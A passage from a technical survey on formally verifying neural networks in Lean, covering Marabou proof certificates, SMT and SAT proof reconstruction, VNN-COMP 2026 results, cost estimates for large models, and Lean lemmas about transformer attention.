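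The complete proof has two parts. The first shows that the abstract network has no counterexample, which a verifier such as Marabou can already prove after some translation. The second shows that the abstract network covers the original, which in the example means proving the limits of 0 and 0.1 and checking the arithmetic that leads to 0.5. Without the second part, a bug in the program that merges neurons could lead to a valid proof about a network that doesn't cover the original.

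If the abstract network has a counterexample that the original doesn't share, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. To save effort, it produces a proof only after an ordinary run has returned "unsat".

Elboher and colleagues explain how to build both parts with Marabou and an abstraction tool called CORA, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave evaluation to future work. They expect smaller networks to give much smaller proofs. But merging neurons also loosens the bounds, which can mean more splits, so the saving will depend on how many neurons a verifier can merge before the property becomes too hard to prove.

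## Turning a solver's answer into a Lean proof

Each leaf of a Marabou proof tree is a list of multipliers that combine linear constraints into a contradiction, which Lean can check. There is still no ready-made way to import a whole tree into Lean, but three tools cover parts of the job: the tactic `linarith`, Lean-SMT (which connects Lean to the solver cvc5), and the tactic `bv_decide` (which works on bits).

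### The worked example with `linarith`

The earlier theorem `net_le` was about the network as a function. A solver's "unsat" is about a list of constraints, and one can state that in Lean too:

```lean
theorem query_unsat (x1 x2 z1 z2 h1 h2 y : ℝ)
    (e1 : z1 = x1 + x2) (e2 : z2 = x1 - x2) (e3 : y = h1 + h2)
    (b1 : x1 ≤ 1) (b2 : -1 ≤ x2) (b3 : x2 ≤ 1)
    (r1 : (0 ≤ z1 ∧ h1 = z1) ∨ (z1 ≤ 0 ∧ h1 = 0))
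    (r2 : (0 ≤ z2 ∧ h2 = z2) ∨ (z2 ≤ 0 ∧ h2 = 0))
    (neg : 5 / 2 ≤ y) : False := by
  rcases r1 with ⟨p1, q1⟩ | ⟨p1, q1⟩ <;>
  rcases r2 with ⟨p2, q2⟩ | ⟨p2, q2⟩ <;>
  linarith
```

The hypotheses are the solver's constraints, including the assumption that y is at least 2.5. The proof doesn't need the lower limit on x1. The conclusion `False` means that no values satisfy all the hypotheses. The two `rcases` lines split on the signs of z1 and z2, which gives four goals, and `linarith` closes each one.

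`linarith` searches for Farkas multipliers with a version of the simplex algorithm. If it finds them, it builds a proof that the sum of the hypotheses, weighted by these multipliers, is a contradiction, and the kernel checks that proof.

Someone who already has the multipliers can skip the search. Here is the case where both ReLUs are on, with the multipliers from leaf 2 of the proof tree in the previous section:

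```lean
example (x1 x2 z1 z2 h1 h2 y : ℝ)
    (e1 : z1 = x1 + x2) (e2 : z2 = x1 - x2) (e3 : y = h1 + h2)
    (b1 : x1 ≤ 1) (q1 : h1 = z1) (q2 : h2 = z2) : y ≤ 2 := by
  linear_combination e3 + q1 + q2 + e1 + e2 + 2 * b1
```

The tactic `linear_combination` multiplies each named fact by its given multiplier, adds the results, and checks that the sum is the goal. A program could write one `linear_combination` line for every leaf of a solver's tree.

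Neither tactic selects which ReLUs to split. The first script splits both ReLUs in every case, and the same approach with 20 ReLUs would create more than a million goals. A script generated from a solver's tree, such as the three-leaf tree in the previous section, could be shorter because it would split only where the solver did.

### Lean-SMT

cvc5 can choose the splits as well as find the multipliers. Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *LEAN-SMT*, describe a tactic that calls it from inside Lean:

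1. The tactic rewrites the goal in first-order logic, with a Lean proof of each change.
2. It translates the negated goal into SMT-LIB and passes it to cvc5.
3. If cvc5 answers "unsat", it returns a proof in which every step applies a named rule.
4. The tactic translates each step into Lean, joins the pieces into a proof of the original goal, and submits that to the kernel.

cvc5's proof format has more than 662 rules, and Lean-SMT supports around 200 of them, or about 30%. For 163 rules, the developers proved a matching Lean theorem. Specialised tactics handle another 37 rules, and the last five rely on Lean programs with correctness proofs, which the kernel evaluates.

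One of the 37 rules adds up a list of inequalities, which is the main step in checking a Farkas certificate. This rule would be awkward to state as a single theorem because the list can mix <, ≤ and =, as well as integers and reals. For the last group of rules, the developers wrote a program, `poly_norm`, that puts two polynomials in a standard form and compares them, so that Lean can confirm that terms cancel. Proving the program correct took about 70 theorems.

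When Lean-SMT can't translate a step, it leaves that step for the user to prove. cvc5's own proofs also occasionally contain holes, meaning steps without a justification, so the results distinguish complete proofs from the rest:

| Benchmarks | Proofs from cvc5 | Accepted by Lean-SMT | Accepted with no holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 problems exported from Isabelle | 2,868 | 2,866 | 2,847 |
| 24,817 problems from the 2024 SMT competition | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
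| The 11,804 competition problems without quantifiers | 9,263 | 5,091 | 4,869 |

On the Isabelle problems, Lean-SMT checked more proofs than Isabelle's own link to an SMT solver, which checked 2,180. Lean-SMT replayed 98% of its proofs in under a second each.

The last row is the most relevant to networks because their queries contain no quantifiers. Lean-SMT accepted only 55% of the proofs in that row. Ethos, an unverified checker written in C++, accepted 96% of a nearly identical set, so most of the failures come from the Lean side. The row mixes many kinds of problems over the integers and reals, so the rate on network queries could be quite different.

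For a whole network, cvc5 is probably a worse bottleneck than the translation. Its predecessor, CVC4, solved none of the eight ACAS Xu queries described earlier. Single leaves are easier, and cvc5 quickly settled those that Marabou's checker had rejected. One could therefore use Marabou for the splitting and call Lean-SMT or `linarith` on each leaf.

Mohamed and colleagues considered having Lean run a checker, itself proved correct, on the solver's whole proof, as SMTCoq does in Coq. They chose to replay the steps instead, partly because Lean's kernel runs programs much more slowly than Coq's, and partly because every change to cvc5's proof format would require a new correctness proof for the checker. The second reason matters less for Marabou, whose proof trees use only splits, multipliers and a short list of lemma rules.

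### Hints instead of a full proof

*Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (Clune, Barbosa and Avigad, 2026) uses cvc5's proof only as a source of hints. Its tactic, QuerySMT, extracts the arithmetic facts that cvc5 derived and used, and discards the rest. Lean's built-in tactic `grind` proves each fact, and Duper, a general-purpose prover written in Lean, combines them into a proof of the goal.

The user gets a script to paste into the file, and the file then no longer calls cvc5. This is useful because SMT solvers are unstable, and even renaming a variable can make a working call fail.

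The table shows how many theorems from Lean's libraries each tool proved, with a limit of 30 seconds per theorem. The cvc5 row counts answers accepted without checking, so it is the most that either QuerySMT or Lean-SMT could prove.

| Tool | Integers (2,058 theorems) | Natural numbers (3,270 theorems) |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5, trusted | 1,137 | 1,486 |
| QuerySMT | 840 | 892 |
| QuerySMT without the hints | 472 | 627 |
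| `grind` alone | 541 | 812 |
| Lean-SMT | 333 | 35 |

The hints clearly help. The comparison with Lean-SMT is less informative, especially for natural numbers, which Lean-SMT doesn't specifically support. Clune and colleagues counted QuerySMT as successful when Duper finished the main argument, even if `grind` couldn't prove one or more of the hints. Across all 9,904 test problems, which included theorems about lists, `grind` failed to prove the full set of hints about 5% of the time. Many of these failures were timeouts on large sets whose hints `grind` could prove individually.

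None of the tests involved real numbers, and the finished scripts were short. Those that needed hints used fewer than two on average. A proof tree with thousands of leaves would need at least one arithmetic fact for nearly every leaf, so Duper would have to combine thousands of facts. Its performance already drops when it is given too many irrelevant facts. Replaying the solver's steps looks more promising for network queries.

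### `bv_decide` and quantized networks

A *quantized* network stores its weights and intermediate values as small integers, often with 8 bits each. Every value is then a short row of bits, and a claim about the network becomes a claim about logic gates, which a SAT solver can decide. (A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables are only true or false.)

Here is the two-ReLU network in 8-bit arithmetic, with the inputs measured in tenths. The range [−1, 1] becomes −10 to 10, and the limit of 2.5 becomes 25:

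```lean
import Std.Tactic.BVDecide

def relu8 (z : BitVec 8) : BitVec 8 :=
  if z.slt 0#8 then 0#8 else z

theorem net8_le (x1 x2 : BitVec 8)
    (h1 : (-10#8).sle x1) (h2 : x1.sle 10#8)
    (h3 : (-10#8).sle x2) (h4 : x2.sle 10#8) :
    (relu8 (x1 + x2) + relu8 (x1 - x2)).sle 25#8 := by
  unfold relu8
  bv_decide
```

`BitVec 8` is the type of 8-bit values, and `slt` and `sle` are "less than" and "at most" for signed numbers. According to Lean's documentation, `bv_decide` negates the goal, simplifies it and turns it into a circuit, using a translation that has been proved correct. It then writes the circuit as a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and runs the SAT solver CaDiCaL. If the clauses have a solution, the tactic stops and reports a counterexample. With 19 in place of 25, one counterexample is x1 = 10 and x2 = 0, where the output is 20.

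If the clauses have no solution, CaDiCaL writes a certificate in the LRAT format. The certificate lists the clauses that the solver derived, each with the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. For example, the solver can derive "a" from "a or b" and "a or not b". To check this step, assume that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true, which makes the second clause false. The certificate ends with an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A Lean program with a soundness proof checks every step, so the result does not depend on CaDiCaL being correct.

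This route also avoids the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic. Addition on `BitVec 8` wraps around as it does in many processors, so 100 + 100 is −56, and the theorem covers that behaviour. But quantized networks usually add up products in a wider format, then rescale and round the sum, and many clip large values instead of letting them wrap. Someone has to write all of these steps in Lean so that they match the hardware. If the model uses Lean's ordinary fixed-width integer types, an option in Lean's *Std.Tactic.BVDecide.Syntax* converts them to bit vectors automatically.

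*Binarized* networks suit the method even better. Their weights and activations are all −1 or +1, which the bits 0 and 1 can represent. The product of two values is +1 exactly when their bits are equal, so counting matching bits replaces multiplication. For example, a unit with five inputs and no added constant outputs +1 when at least three input bits match the corresponding weight bits.

With 8-bit weights, each multiplication becomes a circuit of perhaps a few hundred gates. At 300 gates per weight, a network with 13,000 weights would need about 4 million gates. The SAT solver works only with these gates, so it also can't add two inequalities in one step as `linarith` does.

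*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying a quantized network against a bit-vector property is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe this is harder than verification over real arithmetic, which is NP-complete. The result holds only if the number of bits can grow with the problem. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, so the problem is still in NP.

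In *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting* (2025), Böving, Bhat and colleagues used `bv_decide` to verify more than 7,000 statements from the LLVM compiler. The tactic also solved more problems from a standard SMT collection than CoqQFBV, the previous best verified tool of this kind. These results show that it works well on compiler arithmetic, but a typical compiler rule involves far fewer operations than a neural network.

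### The axiom that `bv_decide` adds

Lean runs the LRAT checker as compiled code and records its answer as an axiom, as it does for `native_decide`. In Breitner's example, the axiom list of `bv_axiomCheck` contains the three standard axioms and `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. The axiom list of `net8_le` would have a similar entry, so its proof isn't a kernel proof as defined earlier.

In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that the older version of this mechanism required trusting an open-ended set of compiler extensions as well as the compiler. One such extension, `@[csimp]`, lets a library replace one function with another in compiled code. Even after the 2026 change, a faulty replacement could make the recorded equation false.

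A user should also search the source for the option `debug.skipKernelTC`. It turns off the certificate check, so the theorem depends on the SAT solver being right.

Mathlib has an older command, `lrat_proof`, that needs no extra axiom because it turns each line of the certificate into a proof step for the kernel. The proof grows with the certificate, and *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that this approach runs out of memory on large ones. Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, runs a proved checker as compiled code while the SAT solver is still writing the certificate. It checked a certificate of around 500 GB using less than 4 GB of memory, and imported 174 TB of certificates for a single geometry problem. For quantized networks, the search for a proof is therefore likely to limit verification more than the size of the certificate does.

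Lean is also used to prove general results about quantization. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) comes with Lean proofs on topics such as error feedback and the range of registers, and a list of the axioms behind each claim. These proofs don't establish a safety property of a particular trained network.

### What an importer for Marabou would need

None of these tools can read a Marabou proof tree. `linarith` takes hypotheses in a Lean file, Lean-SMT takes proofs in cvc5's format, and `bv_decide` takes only problems about Booleans and fixed-width bitvectors. No published work seems to describe a Marabou importer for Lean, or a trained network verified with any of the three, although unpublished code may exist.

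The closest work is *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which combines Marabou with CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL sets ReLUs to on or off, and Marabou tests the resulting linear constraints. If the constraints contradict each other, PICID works backwards through the Farkas proof to find which settings the contradiction used, and CaDiCaL learns a clause that excludes that combination.

PICID writes the whole argument in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs. More than 99% of its proofs passed an independent checker, and for the one query that it answered wrongly, the proof showed which steps could have caused the error. Isabelle can already rebuild Alethe proofs, and two other proof assistants, Rocq and Lambdapi, support part of the format. Isac and colleagues don't list Lean among these proof assistants. An Alethe reader for Lean may be more worth building than a reader for Marabou's own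 format, because it would be useful well beyond neural networks.

Either way, the importer has to use exact fractions. A floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so converting it to a fraction loses nothing. The multipliers may still be slightly wrong because Marabou rounded while computing them, but this is usually harmless and matters only when the contradiction is very narrow. Leaf 2 had the multipliers (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which gave an upper limit of −0.5 for a quantity that should be 0. If the first multiplier were 1.001, the terms would no longer cancel exactly, but the limits on the variables would still give −0.498, which is also a contradiction.

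The importer also needs a checker with a soundness proof. Leaving out bound-tightening lemmas, a tree in Lean could be as simple as this:

```lean
inductive ProofTree where
  | leaf (w : List ℚ)
  | split (i : ℕ) (on off : ProofTree)
```

A leaf holds its multipliers. A split holds the number of a ReLU and a subtree for each of its states. The theorem to prove is

check(Q, T) = true ⟹ Q has no solution,

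where Q is the query and T the tree. The proof is an induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma. At a split, any solution has z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, so it would also solve the query of one of the two subtrees, which the induction rules out. Desmartin and colleagues have proved most of the ingredients in Imandra, so their work is a good guide. Their data type attaches a full query, including its matrix of equations, to every subtree. The type above stores only the number of the ReLU, and the checker works out each subtree's limits itself.

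The last requirement is a proof that Q describes the right network. Marabou simplifies a query before it starts the proof, and neither Marabou nor PICID proves that this step is correct. An importer could switch the simplification off, or build Q in Lean from the graph G and prove that any counterexample to the property of ⟦G⟧ gives a solution of Q. With the second option, users also don't have to trust the program that wrote Marabou's input, because a mistake there would make the check fail. Szeider recommends the same approach for SAT problems.

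### How the proof grows

Checking one leaf means multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results, which takes roughly one multiplication per weight. The work for a whole tree is therefore about

number of leaves × number of weights,

plus the cost of the lemmas.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 weights. The proofs in the 2022 Marabou experiments averaged about 13,000 leaves, so a typical proof needs around 170 million multiplications, one per weight at each leaf. Each leaf holds up to one multiplier for each of about 600 equations, which makes up to 8 million numbers per proof, or about 60 MB at eight bytes each.

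Replaying this with `linarith` would turn each multiplication into several proof steps, perhaps a billion in total, which is almost certainly too many. A proved checker is more realistic. If it ran as compiled code at a million exact multiplications per second, it would finish in about three minutes, but the theorem would then depend on the extra axiom. If it ran in the kernel at 10,000 per second, a full kernel proof would take nearly five hours. Both speeds are guesses, but the fractions should stay short because each weight is multiplied by only one multiplier and one limit.

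Larger networks raise both factors. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, and the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. Checking the leaves in parallel would help, since no leaf depends on another. For SAT problems, lrat-catcher already checks separate cases in parallel as independent Lean files, then combines them with a theorem that the cases cover everything.

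## How large a network can be verified

Checking a proof tree takes work roughly proportional to the number of leaves times the number of weights. Unlike the number of weights, the number of leaves is unknown until a solver has finished. The best evidence of what solvers can finish comes from the VNN-COMP competition. The largest network in the 2026 edition had 138 million parameters, and the winning tool settled every query about it. The same tool failed on more than a third of the queries about two networks with about 70,000 parameters each.

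### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries in total. The time limit averaged a little over two minutes per query, and most tools ran on a rented machine with one 24 GB GPU. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one.

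| Tool | Solved, out of 3,373 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries, but this figure is flattering. Nearly a third of the queries concern tiny sentence classifiers with 128 ReLUs each, and without them the rate is 91%. More than a third of its answers were also counterexamples, which a tool can often find by attacking the network, without computing any bounds.

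SuperSimple gives an idea of how much the harder techniques contribute. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits cases. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. Part of the difference may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on networks of different sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit | Solved |
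|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
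| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, while the standard VGG-16 design has about 13.6 million.

These rates depend partly on the choice of queries. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude every query that a basic version of CROWN could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Some VGG-16 queries, on the other hand, allow only one pixel to change.

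The competition has grown. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 benchmarks in the main track, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16. α,β-CROWN won all three editions. The tools have also become much faster. The original ACAS Xu queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within 116 seconds each. But the VGG-16 benchmark dates from 2022, so the largest networks haven't grown at the same pace.

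### Wrong and conflicting answers

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second tool must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. A tool that wrongly reports a proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The penalties in the table also cover missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of them indicate unsound reasoning. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single penalty came on SoundnessBench, a benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team designed with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

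A false claim of proof could go unnoticed on the transformer benchmark. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. All 200 may well be true, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. For the same reason, the benchmark would probably not expose a tool that returned "proved" every time. Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team found the competition version of Marabou to be unsound on this benchmark, because the commercial optimiser it called could return "infeasible" when counterexamples were expected.

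Rounding causes a different kind of conflict. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could score points. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Suppose a violation requires y ≥ 2.5 and ONNX Runtime returns 2.49995. The tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, because the shortfall is below 0.0001, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that answered "unsat".

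The benchmarks in the main track also came in a new version of the property format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar and strict types. This addresses part of the complaint by Cordeiro and colleagues about undefined formats, though not the part about ONNX. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs of their "unsat" answers.

### What makes a query hard

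A verifier's running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time needed to bound each one. The parameter count mainly affects the time per case, and it predicts even that poorly. For example, VGG-16 applies each convolution filter at many positions in the image, so running it once takes about 15.5 billion multiplications, or 112 per parameter, whereas a fully connected network needs only one per parameter.

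The lattice networks have the opposite problem. Their designer stacked separate computations into one fully connected network, which left many of the weights at zero. They also have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide a square of inputs into a million small squares and bound the network's output on each one. With 3,072 pixel values as inputs, halving each value's range once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

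The number of cases depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, and one benchmark, Relusplitter, varies this directly. Its software rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but stable ReLUs become unstable. To see how such a rewrite can work, suppose that z lies between 1 and 3, so ReLU(z) is simply z. The network could instead compute

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which has the same value but contains two unstable ReLUs. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation now allows an output of 2.5. The two leading tools still solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, with three times the usual limit for the rewritten networks. SuperSimple solved 52.

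A larger input region makes more ReLUs unstable. In the small two-ReLU network, the input (0.5, 0.2) gives z1 = 0.7 and z2 = 0.3. If each input can change by up to 0.1, both pre-activations stay positive, and the network is linear on the whole region. If each can change by up to 0.2, z2 can become negative, and if each can change by up to 0.4, z1 can too. Similarly, changing one pixel in VGG-16 doesn't affect most of the ReLUs in the early layers, because each depends on a small patch of the image. This is probably why a verifier can handle some queries about such a large network.

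Depth tends to add cases because bounds loosen from layer to layer, but the effect isn't consistent. Ren and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN search trees of 163 nodes for an MNIST network labelled L2 and 2,535 for one labelled L4, where the labels apparently refer to the number of layers. But among three networks from the oval21 benchmark, the one labelled "deep" had the smallest trees, with 366 nodes against 896 for the base network. The queries also differed between networks, so depth may not be the only cause of these differences.

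Some operations are especially hard to bound. The traffic-sign classifiers use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If its input can be either negative or positive, even slightly, its separate bounds must span −1 to 1. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so at most nine were true. The vision transformers contain softmax and products of two varying quantities, which also have loose bounds.

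Training can matter more than any of this. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that uses interval bounds and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the six were for CIFAR-10:

| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
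| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The larger region produced far fewer timeouts. Each network was trained for its own region, and training for the larger one gave a less accurate network whose queries were easier to settle. With a fixed network, one would expect a larger region to produce more timeouts. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 and made no real difference at 8/255. Across all six networks, the 2,994 queries that timed out used about 35 days of computing time.

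### What Lean adds to the cost

The competition's tools compute in floating point, mostly on GPUs. For a kernel proof, Lean has to redo the final arithmetic in software. In the controller experiment, TorchLean's software arithmetic took about 80,000 times as long as PyTorch.

Weights also take up more space in Lean. Binary32 stores 0.1 as 13,421,773 / 2^27 in four bytes. The same fraction takes about 20 characters in a Lean file and might take 100 bytes as an expression the kernel can inspect. At 100 bytes per weight, an ACAS Xu network needs 1.3 MB and VGG-16 needs about 14 GB. A compiled checker can instead store whole numbers in an array, at eight bytes each.

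Exact numbers get longer as the calculation proceeds. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers gives up to 48 bits, and multiplying by another weight in the next layer gives up to 72. The checker can prevent this growth by rounding the bounds outwards after each layer, as a floating-point verifier does.

Certificates can be larger than the network. TorchLean's format stores two linear functions of the input for every value in the network. VGG-16 has 13.6 million ReLUs and 150,528 inputs, so if every pixel can change, the certificate needs about 4 trillion coefficients, or 16 TB at four bytes each. If only one pixel can change, only three inputs vary (its red, green and blue values), and the certificate shrinks to about 330 MB. Storing only one slope for each ReLU would take about 54 MB in either case, but Lean would then have to repeat the backward substitution to recover the bounds.

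Computing interval bounds takes twice as many multiplications as running the network. If Lean can do a million exact multiplications per second in compiled code and 10,000 in the kernel, as guessed in the previous section, the kernel could compute the bounds for an ACAS Xu network in about three seconds. VGG-16 would take nearly nine hours in compiled code and 36 days in the kernel, and the resulting bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything useful.

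### An estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters

Suppose someone wants to prove that a language model's next word stays the same under small changes to its internal representation of one prompt. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 7 billion weights in 32 layers and represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 4,096 numbers.
- The prompt has 100 tokens, so the input region is a small box in 409,600 dimensions.
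- Each weight takes part in one multiplication per token. Softmax, normalisation and the products inside attention are left out, so the estimate is too low.
- There is no case splitting.
- Lean runs at the two speeds guessed above, on one processor core.

| Method | Multiplications | Compiled code | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.4 trillion | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| Linear bounds in terms of the input | 570 quadrillion | 18,000 years | 1.8 million years |

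The first row is 7 billion × 100 × 2. The second row is 409,600 times that, because every value now has a coefficient for each input.

Lean could feasibly check interval bounds, but they would almost certainly be too wide to be useful. Even if the intervals only doubled in width at each layer, they would be 4 billion times wider after 32 layers. Lean can check each value's interval separately, given the intervals in the layer before, so a thousand cores could finish the kernel proof in under two days. The weights would take up 56 GB in compiled code or 700 GB as kernel expressions.

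Linear bounds would be tighter, but Lean can't compute them at this scale. Even if Lean's kernel is a hundred times faster than guessed, it would need 18,000 years. A GPU doing 50 trillion multiplications per second could do the same multiplications in about three hours if it had enough memory. The resulting bound still might not be useful, since α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries unsettled on transformers with only two or three layers, even with case splitting. Ten splits in every branch would multiply the work by 1,024.

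### AI-written verifiers and proofs

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was largely written by an AI system. According to Ladner and colleagues, a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It solved nearly as many queries as α,β-CROWN and received no penalties. This is good evidence that the program works, but for most of its 1,947 claims of proof, the only check is that other tools found no counterexample. Certificates would be especially valuable for such a program, because users could then trust its answers without anyone reviewing the code.

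AI systems can also write Lean proofs, and the kernel checks these like any others. The kernel can check every proof in Mathlib, which had about 2 million lines in 2025, so length alone isn't much of an obstacle. Hundreds of contributors worked for years to write those lines, so human writing time has been a tighter limit than checking time.

AI-written proofs could therefore help most with the parts of network verification that mainly need labour. Earlier sections described several missing pieces, such as an importer for Marabou's proof trees, a soundness theorem for a complete tree checker, and derivative bounds for more operations. Each is a large but fairly routine job, so it suits an AI system whose output the kernel checks.

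Writing proofs faster wouldn't tighten a loose bound. For the small network, the triangle relaxation proves y ≤ 3 but can't prove y ≤ 2.5 on its own. An AI system could look for a better argument, such as the one that linked the two ReLUs and avoided splitting. But that argument relied on a simple pattern in the weights, and a trained network may have no pattern that helps. Some true properties probably have no short proof, for the reason given in the section on exact solving.

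Case splitting also makes proofs grow very quickly, because each additional ReLU in a full split doubles the number of cases. Even at one line per case, a full split on 21 ReLUs would need 2^21 (about 2.1 million) lines, roughly the length of Mathlib, and a full split on 31 would need about 2.1 billion.

Theorems about large networks are also much harder to read than ordinary mathematical theorems. A theorem in Mathlib may have a very long proof, but its statement is usually short enough for a mathematician to check. The statement of a theorem about a 7-billion-parameter model includes all 7 billion weights, so no one can confirm by reading it that it describes the right model.

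## Proving properties of parts of a transformer

A single attention head has far fewer weights than the language model that contains it, so people may be able to prove a theorem about the head even when they can't prove one about the whole model. The theorem's usefulness depends on how it combines with theorems about the other parts.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) then processes each token's list separately. Both layers add their results to the lists instead of replacing them, and the running total is called the *residual stream*.

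An attention layer contains one or more heads. A head computes three vectors at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. For position i, it does the following:

```
score of position j:   s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
weight of position j:  w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
output:                Σ_j w_ij v_j
```

Here d is the dimension of q and k, and the middle line is softmax. The output is a weighted average of the values. If two positions have scores 0 and ln 3 and values 2 and 6, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4 and the output is 5.

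Some claims about an attention head are much harder to prove than others. "Later tokens can't affect this output" follows from the architecture and holds for any weights. "This output stays below 3" is a numerical bound, which usually depends on the weights and on a range of inputs. "This head copies the largest number in the list" describes what the head computes, which someone has to work out before proving it.

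### Structural facts

In a language model, the causal mask restricts position i to positions up to i. In Lean, with one number as the value at each position, this looks like:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def attend {n : ℕ} (s : Fin n → Fin n → ℝ)
    (v : Fin n → ℝ) (i : Fin n) : ℝ :=
  (∑ j ∈ Finset.Iic i, Real.exp (s i j) * v j) /
    ∑ j ∈ Finset.Iic i, Real.exp (s i j)

theorem attend_causal {n : ℕ} (s s' : Fin n → Fin n → ℝ)
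    (v v' : Fin n → ℝ) (i : Fin n)
    (hs : ∀ j ≤ i, s i j = s' i j) (hv : ∀ j ≤ i, v j = v' j) :
    attend s v i = attend s' v' i := by
  have a : ∑ j ∈ Finset.Iic i, Real.exp (s i j) * v j
      = ∑ j ∈ Finset.Iic i, Real.exp (s' i j) * v' j :=
    Finset.sum_congr rfl fun j hj => by
      rw [hs j (Finset.mem_Iic.mp hj), hv j (Finset.mem_Iic.mp hj)]
  have b : ∑ j ∈ Finset.Iic i, Real.exp (s i j)
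      = ∑ j ∈ Finset.Iic i, Real.exp (s' i j) :=
    Finset.sum_congr rfl fun j hj => by
      rw [hs j (Finset.mem_Iic.mp hj)]
  unfold attend
  rw [a, b]
```

`Finset.Iic i` is the set of positions up to i. The theorem states that if two inputs agree up to position i, the head's outputs at i are equal. It holds for a head of any size because it doesn't refer to the weights. The MLP layers work on one position at a time, so if every attention layer has this property, the whole model does too, by induction on the layers.

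TorchLean defines attention so that a masked position gets a weight of exactly zero. George and colleagues describe causality as a set of formal contracts and regression tests. For state-space models, which read tokens one at a time and update a running state, they report lemmas showing that adding later inputs leaves earlier outputs unchanged. They don't list an equivalent theorem for a complete GPT-style model.

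TorchLean's best-known result about attention concerns FlashAttention, which saves memory by processing positions in blocks. The theorem states that the fused operator equals ordinary masked attention. In the paper's schematic listing, the proof is `rfl`, meaning that the two sides are equal by definition, because the listing defines the fused operator as ordinary attention and ignores the block sizes. A compiler can use the theorem to justify replacing several graph nodes with one fused node, but the theorem is not evidence that processing positions in blocks produces the right answer.

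Proving that would take a definition of the block algorithm itself. The algorithm keeps the largest score so far, m, and two running sums:

S = Σ exp(s_j − m) and T = Σ exp(s_j − m)·v_j

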